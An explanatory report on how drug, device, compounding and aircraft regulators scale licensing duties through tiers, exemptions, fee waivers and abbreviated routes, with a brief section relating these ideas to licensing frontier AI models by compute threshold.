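# Tiered duties, exemptions and regulatory sandboxes in product-safety licensing, and whether they carry over to frontier AI

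## Why does a safety licence weigh more on a small firm, and what can lighten it?

In product-safety law, licensing means that a product or firm needs official approval before it may enter the market. Regulators apply it to medicines, aircraft, many medical devices and many financial products. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes extending licensing to artificial intelligence (AI), describes a strict form in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft this way. Much of the cost of approval is the same for small and large applicants, and regulators have several ways to reduce it. Some heads of AI companies, researchers and policymakers have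 backed approval rules for the most capable AI models, so the question of who can afford a licence now applies to AI too.

The American drug rule grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The firm had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to refuse; amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

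The main alternative to licensing is liability after harm, under which anyone may sell and injured people can sue. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that decide between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Ability to pay matters most for small firms, because a firm that would go bankrupt under a large judgment has less reason to fear one. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It studied kinds of medical device that the FDA had moved into its lightest class, where makers lose a legal defence that complying with the heavier rules had given them. Serious injuries fell, but the improvement was concentrated among larger firms.

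A disclosure duty is lighter than either. It requires a firm to publish or report facts about its product and leaves the judgement to buyers or investors, as US securities law does for most public share offerings. Under a licence, a regulator makes that judgement, and buyers get some benefit from the added expense. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American rules for medical devices and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American tests, though testing also delays market entry and makes it more expensive.

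### Where the money and the time go

A licence burdens an applicant in four ways. The applicant must produce evidence, which requires tests, trials, documents and staff to prepare them. It pays fees to whoever examines the evidence. It cannot sell the product while it waits for a decision. It is also unsure what the regulator will accept, so it may run the wrong tests or more tests than it needs.

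Fees are the most visible of these costs and often the smallest. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices above the lowest risk class. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) put the average full cost of first obtaining one common certificate, which covers a manufacturer's quality-control system, at about €642,000. The notified body's fee averaged about €43,000, or 7 per cent of that. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from separate surveys and only 25 manufacturers supplied the larger one. Evidence also costs more for more hazardous devices. Manufacturers reported spending about €28,000 on the clinical evaluation of a reusable surgical instrument and up to €250,000 for a device in the highest risk class.

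Delay and uncertainty are harder to price. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first firm to bring a new kind of device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer for approval than the firms that followed it. By the study's rough calculation, a delay that long adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The wait was mostly not due to the novelty of the technology. Approval times fell when the regulator published objective guidelines, which suggests that the lack of a written standard caused part of the delay. Small firms were less likely to be the first to bring a new kind of device. At a roundtable held by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a representative of the venture-capital industry warned that uncertain approval timelines can deter funding, especially for firms with limited resources.

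### A worked example

Suppose approval costs 10 million for every applicant. That is 50 per cent of a year's sales for a young firm that will sell 20 million a year once licensed, and 0.5 per cent for a company that sells 2 billion a year. Over five years, the shares fall to 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent of sales, but the young firm's share is a hundred times larger over any period.

This comparison assumes that each company needs only one approval. If the large company's 2 billion came from a hundred products that each needed a licence, it would pay 1 billion in all, the same 50 per cent as the small company. The burden therefore falls mainly on products with small sales, whoever makes them, when each product needs a licence, and on small companies when the maker needs one. In either case, the large company still has experience with the regulator and an income to support itself.

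Income matters when the decision is delayed. Suppose the young firm has 18 million in cash and spends 1 million a month, including approval work, so its cash lasts eighteen months. It expects a decision in month 12, which would leave 6 million for the launch. If the decision slips to month 24, the firm runs out of cash in month 18. It then needs 6 million to reach the decision and another 6 million to replace the launch money. This 12 million is more than the approval costs, and the firm has to raise it while it has nothing it can legally sell. A large company that keeps an identical team waiting also spends an extra 12 million, but that is 0.6 per cent of its sales.

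Rogers found that when the FDA moved established kinds of device from its most strictly regulated class to the middle one, the number of firms entering with their first device rose by 600 per cent relative to comparable devices. The largest gains in innovation came from smaller firms with little regulatory experience.

### When is relief worth its price?

That a cost weighs more on small firms does not yet justify sparing them. The legal scholar Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), set out the economic case with a simple model. Let *F* be the fixed cost of complying with a rule, *S* the size of the regulated activity, *a* the further cost per unit of size and *b* the benefit per unit of size, meaning chiefly the harm the rule prevents. Exempting the activity makes sense when costs exceed benefits:

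F + aS > bS, or equivalently S < F / (b − a)

If, over a single year, compliance costs the 10 million from the example plus 5 per cent of sales, and prevents harm worth 25 per cent of sales, the cut-off is sales of 50 million (10 million divided by 0.20). Regulating the young firm costs 11 million and prevents 5 million of harm, while regulating the large one costs 110 million and prevents 500 million.

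Small firms may do more harm for their size, and the law professor Richard Pierce has put forward a version of this objection to exempting them. Bradford replies that this would lower the cut-off but not remove it, because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero with its size while the fixed cost stays the same. The reply holds only if harm also shrinks with size, which it would not for a maker with few sales whose product could injure people far beyond its customers. Bradford accepts that exemptions also have costs. Regulators must police the boundary, firms must work out which side of it they are on, and some will restructure to stay below it. In the example, exempting the young firm gains 6 million, so an exemption that cost more than that to run would be a mistake. Kaplow, in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that an exemption shifts harmful activity towards exempt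 firms.

Evidence that small firms bear the heavier burden is mixed. One estimate that Bradford cites put federal compliance costs in 2000 at $6,975 per employee in US firms with fewer than twenty staff, 60 per cent above the figure for larger firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of wages that firms spent on regulatory work between 2002 and 2014. They found that it peaked at firms of about 500 employees, roughly 40 per cent above the share at small or large firms. Lighter rules protect small firms, and large firms can give the work to specialists. But the measure covers existing firms and does not separately capture the one-off cost of setting up to comply, which is much of what a first licence involves. The peak at mid-sized firms is therefore compatible with a high barrier to entry, and may partly result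 from the lighter rules for small firms.

### The tools

| Tool | What it is | Which costs it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered duties | Obligations that grow in steps with a measured trait, such as hazard or sales | Evidence and usually delay, for applicants in the lower tiers |
| Exemption | A rule that frees a defined product, firm or activity from a duty that would otherwise apply | Every cost of the duty it removes, though a firm must still establish that it qualifies |
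| Waiver | A regulator's decision to lift a rule or fee for one applicant, usually with conditions | Fees or evidence, depending on what the regulator lifts; having to ask can add uncertainty |
| Abbreviated route | An approval path that lets an applicant rely on evidence already accepted for an earlier product | Evidence above all, and often delay |
| Regulatory sandbox | A time-limited trial on real users under a regulator's supervision, with limits on scale and sometimes relaxed rules | Uncertainty, and the wait for a first user; sometimes evidence |

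Economists have often used "tiering" more narrowly to mean lighter requirements for smaller firms, as in Brock and Evans's *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). The FDA instead tiers medical devices by risk. Class I generally requires only that the maker register its facility. Class II usually goes through a shorter route, 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Class III generally requires full approval with clinical evidence. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms that put the average cost at $24 million for the 510(k) route, with a delay of ten months, and $75 million for full approval. Part of that gap exists because 510(k) products are simpler, so the route itself saves less than the full difference. Even $24 million is more than a year's sales for the young firm in the example.

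Reducing a cost helps little if the cost was small to begin with. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a pending proposal to amend the EU's device rules would require notified bodies to cut their fees by at least half for micro enterprises, the smallest manufacturers, and by at least a quarter for small ones. Halving the €43,000 fee would save a little over 3 per cent of the €642,000 average cost. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, opposes the discounts and wants more predictable requirements. It has an interest in the outcome because its members would lose income, but the cost figures lend its position some support.

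### What relief can depend on

Lawmakers can tie relief to the hazard of the product, the number of people exposed to it, the size of the firm, or the stage of development. The FDA's classes are based on hazard. Another part of the European proposal is based on exposure. According to the European Commission, notified bodies would halve their fees for devices that fewer than 12,000 patients use a year. The discounts for micro and small enterprises are based on firm size.

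A product's early stage of development can be a reason for or against lighter duties. A product on trial with a few dozen volunteers can do less damage than one on general sale, and its maker has no revenue yet, so lighter duties seem reasonable. But when a technology is new, nobody yet knows how the product fails, and people learn the most from testing it before sale. Rogers found that easing the rules harmed safety least for mature types of device.

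Relief for low-hazard products rests on the argument that there is less harm to prevent, which applies to a multinational's tongue depressor as much as to a start-up's. Relief for small firms is instead justified by cost and competition, since a pacemaker is no safer because a firm of ten people made it. Firm size can stand in for exposure, since a firm with few customers usually puts few people at risk, and Bradford accepts such proxies where the real quantity is hard to measure. But when a small firm's product puts many people at risk, the case for letting the firm submit weaker evidence fails. Lower fees, quicker answers and clearer guidance avoid this problem because they leave the safety test unchanged. Keeping a small firm in business is not enough to justify relaxing that test. By Bradford's reasoning, if the harm a rule prevents is worth more than the full cost of applying it, the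 firm should comply, merge with others to share the cost, or close.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The term has no single agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes, and some versions add that the model could have capabilities dangerous to public safety. Several laws instead rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and places it in a heavier tier. Compute is a proxy for hazard of the kind Bradford describes. *Certified Safe* would also use a compute threshold, but it lists the threshold's possible failure to filter out safe models among the main difficulties of a licensing scheme. Anyone can download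 the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas the FDA's inspectors could still retrieve 234 gallons of the poisonous elixir in 1937. People who hold a copy can also alter it, and according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) the alterations that pose the greatest safety risks require negligible computing power.

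## How do medicines regulators make entry cheaper while keeping the approval test?

Medicines regulators hold a new drug to the same standard of safety and effectiveness whatever the size of the firm that developed it. Most of the help for small firms comes as lower fees, later payment and early advice about what to test. When regulators do accept less evidence, it is usually because of the type of product. The maker of a generic can rely on the original drug's trials, and many low-risk devices need no review. American law also exempts pharmacists who mix medicines to order, and in 2012 a company whose business had grown beyond what that exemption covered caused one of the country's worst drug disasters.

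### Fees and advice

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FDA charges $4,600,753 to review a new drug that needs clinical data and half that for one that doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The seller of an approved drug then pays $416,857 a year for each strength on the market, for up to five strengths per application.

A small business can have the FDA's application fee waived once. FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* defines a small business as one with fewer than 500 employees, including those of affiliates (companies under common control). The firm must request the waiver in writing, and it still pays annual fees and the full application fee for its second drug. The law allows other waivers, such as when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, but the law firm WSGR reports that the FDA generally refuses these to companies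 with more than $20 million in working capital.

For a firm that spends $1 million a month, the first-application waiver pays for more than four months of work, but the evidence for approval costs more than the waiver saves. Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*, put the median cost of a single pivotal trial, the kind that supplies the main proof for approval, at $19 million. As RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains, the agency sets its rates by weighing the resources it needs against the number of applications it expects, so other applicants largely cover the waived fee.

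Congress renews the fee system every five years, and the current authority ends in September 2027. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) describes the terms that the FDA and the industry have negotiated for 2028 to 2032. Only companies based in the United States could claim the small-business waiver. Any applicant would pay half the fee if its evidence included an early-stage trial anchored in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027. At present rates this discount is worth $2.3 million to a start-up or a multinational, so it depends on the trial's location and does little to favour small firms. Neither change alters what an applicant has to prove. At a meeting in April, according to minutes from the FDA (2026), patient and consumer groups questioned the emphasis on early trials, and some suggested that later ones might matter more for patients' access. The agency must send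 its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

The EMA has a lower ceiling for small firms, which must have fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A company with 300 employees can therefore qualify as small with the FDA but not with the EMA. But the EMA offers more kinds of help. Its *Financial advantages of SME status* lists a 90 per cent discount on scientific advice, in which the agency's experts comment on a firm's planned studies, and free translation of product information into the EU's languages. A small firm can also delay paying the application fee until 45 days after the final decision, according to the EMA's *Fees for human medicines*. If the application fails, the agency may waive the fee, provided that the firm took its scientific advice into account.

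Under that last rule, the firm owes the fee only if it ends up with a product to sell. This encourages it to ask for advice before it spends money on the wrong trial, which would cost far more than the fee. To stop larger companies from using a small one's status, EMA's *Decision of the Executive Director* (2026) ends the relief when a firm licenses the medicine to a larger company, or when a takeover pushes it over the limits. Any postponed fee then falls due. A firm that outgrows the limits without a takeover keeps its status until it has exceeded them for two accounting periods in a row.

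Small firms still fail the European test more often than larger ones. EMA (2026), a report on twenty years of support for small firms, gives a success rate of 64 per cent for their applications for human medicines between 2021 and 2025. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* records 104 positive opinions, 7 negative ones and 20 withdrawals across applicants of every size, a success rate of 79 per cent if withdrawals count as failures. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the 2025 total includes many copies of older medicines. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found a wider gap, with 40 per cent of small companies' applications succeeding compared with 93 per cent of other companies', but only 11 of the 96 applications came from small companies.

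So the discounts do not seem to have made the approval test less strict. It is harder to tell whether the EMA's scientific advice helps. Small firms use it heavily, making 710 of the 3,085 requests the agency received from 2021 to 2025, but that does not show how they would have done without it.

The EU has also just rewritten its medicines law. The final vote was on 25 November (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026), with entry into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). The main regulation applies 24 months later (HSF Kramer, *Overview and Legislative Timeline*, 2026). It shortens the authorisation procedure from 210 days to 180 and introduces regulatory sandboxes for new therapies (A&O Shearman, *EU pharma package*). The 30-day saving is modest compared with the 421 days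 the average medicine took in 2025 from the start of evaluation to the European Commission's decision. That total is partly due to the official clock stopping while a company answers questions. The small cancer-drug companies took 483 days against 356 for the others, and most of the difference arose while the clock was stopped, a delay that a shorter limit for the regulator does not address.

Small firms were already at a disadvantage before Congress introduced application fees in 1992. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), L. G. Thomas studied how FDA rules affected the research productivity of American drug companies of different sizes, meaning roughly the new drugs they got from their research. Small firms suffered severe losses. Large firms lost little, and the sales they gained because fewer rivals reached the market more than made up for the loss. Drug discovery may have slowed for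 scientific reasons in the decades studied, but a general slowdown would not by itself explain why small firms did so much worse. The harm Thomas found must have come from burdens other than fees, such as evidence requirements and delay, and a fee waiver leaves those in place.

### Rare diseases

Orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract much investment, get relief that depends on the number of patients. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 mainly covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. For seven years after the FDA approves an orphan drug, it will generally not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. The maker can also claim a tax credit, now 25 per cent of qualifying trial costs, and pays no application fee unless the application also covers a common disease. The legal standard of proof stays the same, though trials are often small because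 there are few patients.

Large companies can claim all of this too. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, which compared American and European decisions, attributed 56 per cent of the FDA's orphan approvals to large companies and 30 per cent to small ones. The odds of obtaining European authorisation were 71 per cent lower for the small companies' drugs than for the large companies' drugs. A small American firm may not try to sell in Europe, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that European regulators judged the small companies' drugs to be worse.

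The EMA combines the two grounds for relief. It waives the whole application fee for an orphan drug from a small firm but takes only 10 per cent off for a large firm. The American proposals would instead narrow the relief by product. A company whose drug had been exempt from the fee as an orphan would pay half the full fee when first seeking approval of that drug for a common disease. Osborne Clarke (2026) reports that the new law in Europe creates tiers of orphan incentives.

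### Testing on people before approval

A firm needs human trials to win approval for a drug, but American law forbids it to ship an unapproved drug across state lines. It can get a conditional exemption for trials by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). The firm sends the FDA its animal test results, details of how it makes the drug, the trial plan and the qualifications of the doctors who will run the trial. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or stop the trial. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and participants must give informed consent. The firm may not market the drug, and it must report serious unexpected reactions quickly, within seven days if they are fatal or life-threatening.

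Trials then expose more people in steps. In phase 1, researchers look for side effects and a tolerable dose, usually in 20 to 80 people, who are often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they test whether the drug seems to work in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies most of the evidence for approval. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3. At these rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases, and most of the failures happen before phase 3, while few people are taking the drug. A small firm can also use good early results to raise money for the next trial.

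Testing a drug on only a few people limits how many it can hurt, but not how badly. In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody from a small German company called TeGenero, in a phase 1 trial that Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had authorised. They were dosed within minutes of one another, and all six suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had dosed one man and waited, they could have spared the other five. European guidance later called for such a wait between participants in first trials on people. TeGenero became insolvent within months, which illustrates Shavell's point that a small firm may be unable to pay for the harm it does.

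The MHRA also sorts trials by risk. Since October 2023, it has offered a faster route for some late-stage trials whose risk is close to that of ordinary care, clearing them within 14 days instead of 30. Sponsors of any size can use this route if their trial qualifies.

### Copies of approved drugs

Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug in the United States generally had to prove again that the drug was safe and effective. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year created an abbreviated route. The maker of a generic shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and is taken the same way. It must also show that the two are bioequivalent, meaning they deliver the drug to the bloodstream at about the same rate and to the same extent.

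In the usual test, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the copy and the original at different times, and researchers measure the drug's peak concentration and total exposure in their blood. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the copy to the original, with a 90 per cent confidence interval. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 per cent. A copy with an average ratio of 95 per cent would pass if the interval ran from 88 to 103, but fail if it ran from 78 to 116, because the true ratio could then plausibly be below 80 per cent.

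This is much less evidence than an original drug needs, but regulators lose little by accepting it. They already know what the active ingredient does, so repeating the large trials would put patients through an experiment with a known result. Generics rose from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 per cent in recent years. However, the first firm with a new drug cannot use this route, and it would earn less if others could copy the drug immediately, so the law protects the original for a time. The new European rules allow up to 11 years of combined protection, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026).

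Generic makers pay $375,684 per application, RAPS reports, plus an annual fee that depends on whether they hold up to five approved generics (small), six to nineteen (medium) or twenty or more (large). A large firm pays $1,927,291 a year, ten times as much as a small one. But the fee per product can still be much higher for a small firm. A small firm with a single generic pays $192,729 for it, while a large firm with two hundred pays less than $10,000 for each.

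### Devices

Medical device rules tie the amount of evidence they require to hazard more plainly than drug rules do. The table lists the main US routes to market, with fees for the year ending September 2027.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I, mostly exempt from review | Tongue depressor | Compliance with general rules, such as registration | No review fee if exempt | No review fee if exempt |
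| 510(k), mostly Class II | Powered wheelchair | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally sold | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | First device of its kind | That general rules, or special ones for that kind of device, can keep the risk acceptable | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval, Class III | Pacemaker | Safety and effectiveness, generally with clinical evidence | $636,732 | $159,183 |

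According to the consultancy The FDA Group, device makers with annual sales of up to $100 million qualify for the lower fees, and those with sales of up to $30 million also qualify for a fee waiver on their first premarket approval application. The discount on a 510(k) application is $21,490, less than 0.1 per cent of the route's $24 million average cost in the survey that Rogers cites. A device's hazard class affects its maker's costs far more than the maker's size does.

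Substantial equivalence means the new device has the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate, and either the same technical features or different ones that raise no new kind of safety question. The maker must then show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This test is looser than the one for generics, which must each closely match one original. A device may differ a little from a predicate that itself differed from an earlier one, and these differences can add up over many steps.

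In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal, through the 510(k) route without requiring a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled the ASR line in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Some 93,000 people worldwide had received one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearance, back through dozens of devices and more than fifty years. DePuy belonged to Johnson & Johnson, so a stricter rule for small firms would not have caught the problem, which lay in the evidence that the route accepted from firms of any size.

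A device with no predicate falls into Class III automatically, even if its risk is low. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 so that the maker of such a device could ask for a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it sets special rules for the device, which then becomes a predicate for later ones. The first maker pays $191,020 and works out with the FDA what counts as enough evidence. Its competitors can then use the 510(k) route for $28,653.

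*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, by Ariel Stern, found that first entrants also wait longer for approval in Class III, the highest-risk category of medical devices. Earlier research on drugs had found that early entrants had an advantage, which suggests that going first need not bring a longer review. A regulator can reduce the delay at little expense by publishing guidelines that explain what it expects, without lowering the standard for approval.

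### The compounding exemption

Pharmacists have long mixed, or compounded, medicines for patients whom standard products do not suit, such as a child who cannot swallow a tablet. Requiring a clinical trial for each mixture would end the practice. In 1997 Congress therefore exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval and federal manufacturing standards by adding section 503A to the federal drug law. The main condition was a prescription for a named patient, although a pharmacist could prepare limited quantities in advance. The states kept responsibility for day-to-day supervision.

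The section also restricted advertising, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck that part down as a breach of free speech. Federal appeals courts then disagreed over whether the rest of the section survived, which left the FDA's powers uncertain in much of the country.

The New England Compounding Center (NECC) held a pharmacy licence in Massachusetts but shipped drugs in bulk to clinics across the United States. Some of its orders used invented patient names to look like prescriptions. State and federal inspectors had known of problems there since 2002, and the FDA sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but it stayed open.

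In 2012 NECC made three batches of methylprednisolone acetate that were contaminated with mould. Doctors inject this steroid near the spine to relieve back pain, and NECC's product contained no preservative. NECC sent more than 17,000 vials to clinics in 23 states, and doctors injected nearly 14,000 people with the drug from these batches. On 18 September a Tennessee doctor alerted the state health department to a patient with fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. NECC recalled the batches eight days later. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention eventually counted 753 infected people in 20 states, of whom 64 died, and later reports put the deaths above 100.

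Investigators found mould and bacteria in the rooms where NECC prepared sterile drugs, and learned that it had shipped products before sterility test results came back. A jury convicted its head pharmacist, Barry Cadden, of racketeering and fraud in 2017 but acquitted him of murder. The company filed for bankruptcy within three months of the recall, and victims had to rely on a fund of about $200 million, to which the company's owners, insurers and other defendants contributed.

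The exemption was based on the assumption that a pharmacist's mistake would hurt one patient or a few. Requiring a named patient for every order was a reasonable way to limit the number of people exposed, but it worked only if somebody checked the orders. NECC was small by drug-manufacturing standards, but a single batch could still reach thousands of people, so a limit on staff or sales would have been a poor substitute for a limit on the number of patients exposed.

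Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which split compounding into two categories. Section 503A lost its advertising restrictions but still covers pharmacies that fill prescriptions for individual patients. A new section, 503B, covers "outsourcing facilities", which may ship sterile drugs in bulk without a prescription for each patient. These facilities must register with the FDA, follow federal manufacturing standards, accept inspections on a risk-based schedule, report serious side effects, and give the agency a list of their products twice a year. Congress kept their products exempt from FDA approval, and so from clinical trials, but restored federal control of manufacturing.

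Under the 2013 Act, an outsourcing facility with sales of up to $1 million a year pays about a third of the normal annual fee but must meet the same manufacturing standards as other facilities. Registration is voluntary, because a pharmacy can stay under section 503A if it fills only individual prescriptions. A pharmacy that ships in bulk without registering loses the protection of both section 503A and section 503B. Its products then become unapproved drugs that it may not legally sell, though the FDA has to detect the violation before it can enforce the ban.

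## How does aviation fit certification to the aircraft and its use?

Medicines regulators mostly keep one standard of proof and make it cheaper to reach. Aviation regulators, whose system some proposals for licensing AI models copy, change the standard itself. Dourado points out in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* that an amateur who builds a two-seater in a garage can get permission to fly it after a single inspection, while an airliner can cost billions of dollars to develop and certify. The standard depends on how many people are aboard, whether they chose the risk and who is on the ground below, and hardly at all on the size of the maker.

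### Three certificates

A company that sells finished aircraft in the usual way needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design. The applicant and the agency first settle which safety standards apply, and the applicant then shows through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets them. A production certificate approves the factory. The agency audits the maker's quality system, after which, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the maker can get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing". This third certificate confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. European rules divide approval in much the same way.

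The type certificate is the expensive certificate, and it costs a maker nearly the same whether it sells ten aircraft or a thousand. The FAA charges American applicants no fee for it, so a fee discount like the one for new drugs would not lower their costs. Regulators can lower them only by asking for less evidence or by no longer requiring a type certificate.

### From ultralights to airliners

The FAA certifies aircraft along what it calls a safety continuum. *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), its proposal to widen one of the lighter categories, explains that the rigour of certification depends on the public's exposure to risk. An aeroplane with 19 passengers needs stricter approval than one with two to four seats because a crash would kill more people.

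| Category | Who may be aboard | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralight (Part 103) | One person, for recreation | Nothing in advance, if the craft stays within limits on weight, speed and fuel |
| Amateur-built | The pilot and, after test flights, unpaid passengers | That amateurs did most of the work; one inspection of the finished aircraft |
| Light-sport | Up to four people in an aeroplane, with no passengers or cargo for hire | The maker's own statement that the aircraft meets industry standards the FAA accepts |
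| Small aeroplane (Part 23) | Up to 19 passengers, who may be paying | Type and production certificates, with standards that rise over four levels |
| Airliner (Part 25) | Any number of paying passengers | Type and production certificates, under the strictest standards |

Part 103 of the federal aviation rules lets anyone fly an ultralight without a pilot's licence, a registration or any certificate for the craft. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, carry no more than five gallons of fuel and go no faster than 55 knots. The pilot must fly in daylight and keep away from built-up areas. The craft has only one seat and is too light and slow to do much damage to anyone else, so the pilot who accepts the risk bears nearly all of it.

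Amateur-built aircraft can be much faster and heavier. The FAA exempts them from type certification if people building for their own education or recreation did most of the construction, which pilots call the 51 per cent rule. An inspector reviews the documents and looks over the finished aircraft once. The owner must then fly it without passengers over thinly populated areas for a test period, usually of 25 or 40 hours. Afterwards the owner can carry passengers but cannot charge them, and must tell them that the aircraft is experimental.

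Most builders now start from a commercial kit, so a company can repeatedly sell nearly half of a finished aeroplane without certifying the design. The compounding exemption for pharmacists also began with individual craftsmen and came to cover businesses. Unlike a compounded drug, each kit needs an owner willing to spend months or years assembling it, which limits how many people a bad design can reach.

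### The light-sport category

In 2004 the FAA created a light-sport category between amateur-built and fully certified aircraft. A light-sport aircraft had at most two seats and, if it flew from land, weighed no more than 1,320 pounds. Makers did not need a type certificate. They agreed on technical standards with the FAA and others through an industry body, and each maker declared that its aircraft complied.

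Makers had produced more than 5,300 aircraft of over 200 models by January 2023. Since 2011 their fatal accident rate has been between those of comparable amateur-built and fully certified aeroplanes, as the FAA intended. But the FAA assessed 14 makers in a review completed in 2010, and most of the facilities could not fully substantiate their declarations. The agency responded with regular audits, so the accident figures come from a system with more official checking than the original rule provided for.

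The FAA relied on that record when it widened the category in July 2025. The new rule, known as MOSAIC, removes the weight limit and allows four seats in aeroplanes (FAA, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*). Owners may use some of these aircraft for paid work such as aerial surveying, but not to carry paying passengers. The maximum speed allowed rises from 120 to 250 knots (FAA, *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View*, 2025). An aeroplane must still be able to fly as slowly as 61 knots with its flaps extended, which helps keep landing and crash speeds low. The provisions on certifying aircraft took effect on 24 July 2026.

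One of the FAA's arguments in *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* is that lighter rules can improve safety by attracting people to light-sport aircraft who would otherwise choose something with even less oversight, such as an amateur-built aeroplane. But the rules could also lead makers to choose less oversight. A firm designing a new four-seater for private owners used to need a type certificate and can now declare compliance instead. Safety improves overall only if the first effect outweighs the second, and there are far too few accident data since July 2026 to tell whether it does.

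### Small aeroplanes and airliners

Once an aircraft carries paying passengers, its maker generally needs a type certificate, but the standards vary. In 2017 the FAA replaced many of Part 23's detailed design instructions with broader safety goals, which makers can meet by following accepted industry standards. It also sorted small aeroplanes into four levels by passenger seats: up to one, two to six, seven to nine, and ten to nineteen. If an engine fails soon after take-off, a twin-engined aeroplane in the top level must be able to climb 2 metres for every 100 it travels forward, while a slower twin with seven to nine seats must climb only 1 metre.

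The gap is much wider for failures that would destroy the aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA asks airliner designers to show that the probability of such a failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. In a 2011 circular, the agency accepted one in a million for the simplest small aeroplanes, which have a single piston engine and weigh up to 6,000 pounds.

Suppose 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year with 150 people aboard, and 1,000 small aeroplanes each fly 100 hours a year with three aboard. If one system on each aircraft fails at exactly the permitted rate and every failure kills everyone aboard, an average of 0.45 people a year would die on the airliners and 0.3 on the small aeroplanes. The airliner standard is a thousand times stricter, but expected deaths are similar because the airliners fly thirty times as many hours with fifty times as many people.

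None of this depends on the maker's size. A start-up that designs an airliner must satisfy Part 25 in full. Cessna, one of the largest makers of small aircraft, used the 2004 light-sport rule to sell a two-seater called the Skycatcher. Small firms benefit from the lighter categories only because they can afford to develop the kinds of aircraft those categories cover.

### The safety record of amateur-built aircraft

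The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, measured the risk at the lighter end of the certification scale in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). These aircraft made up nearly 10 per cent of the US general aviation fleet (broadly, civil aircraft outside airline and charter service) and flew only about 4 per cent of its hours, but they had about 15 per cent of its accidents in 2011 and 21 per cent of its fatal ones. Their fatal accident rate per hour between 2001 and 2010 was about four times that of similar factory-built aircraft.

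Lighter certification accounts for only part of that gap. Pilots in the amateur-built accidents had at least as much total flying experience as other pilots, but much less in the type of aircraft they were flying. Of the 224 accidents in 2011, 32 happened during the test period and 14 on a new owner's first flight in a second-hand aircraft. Engine failure and loss of control were the most common events, while structural failure was rare.

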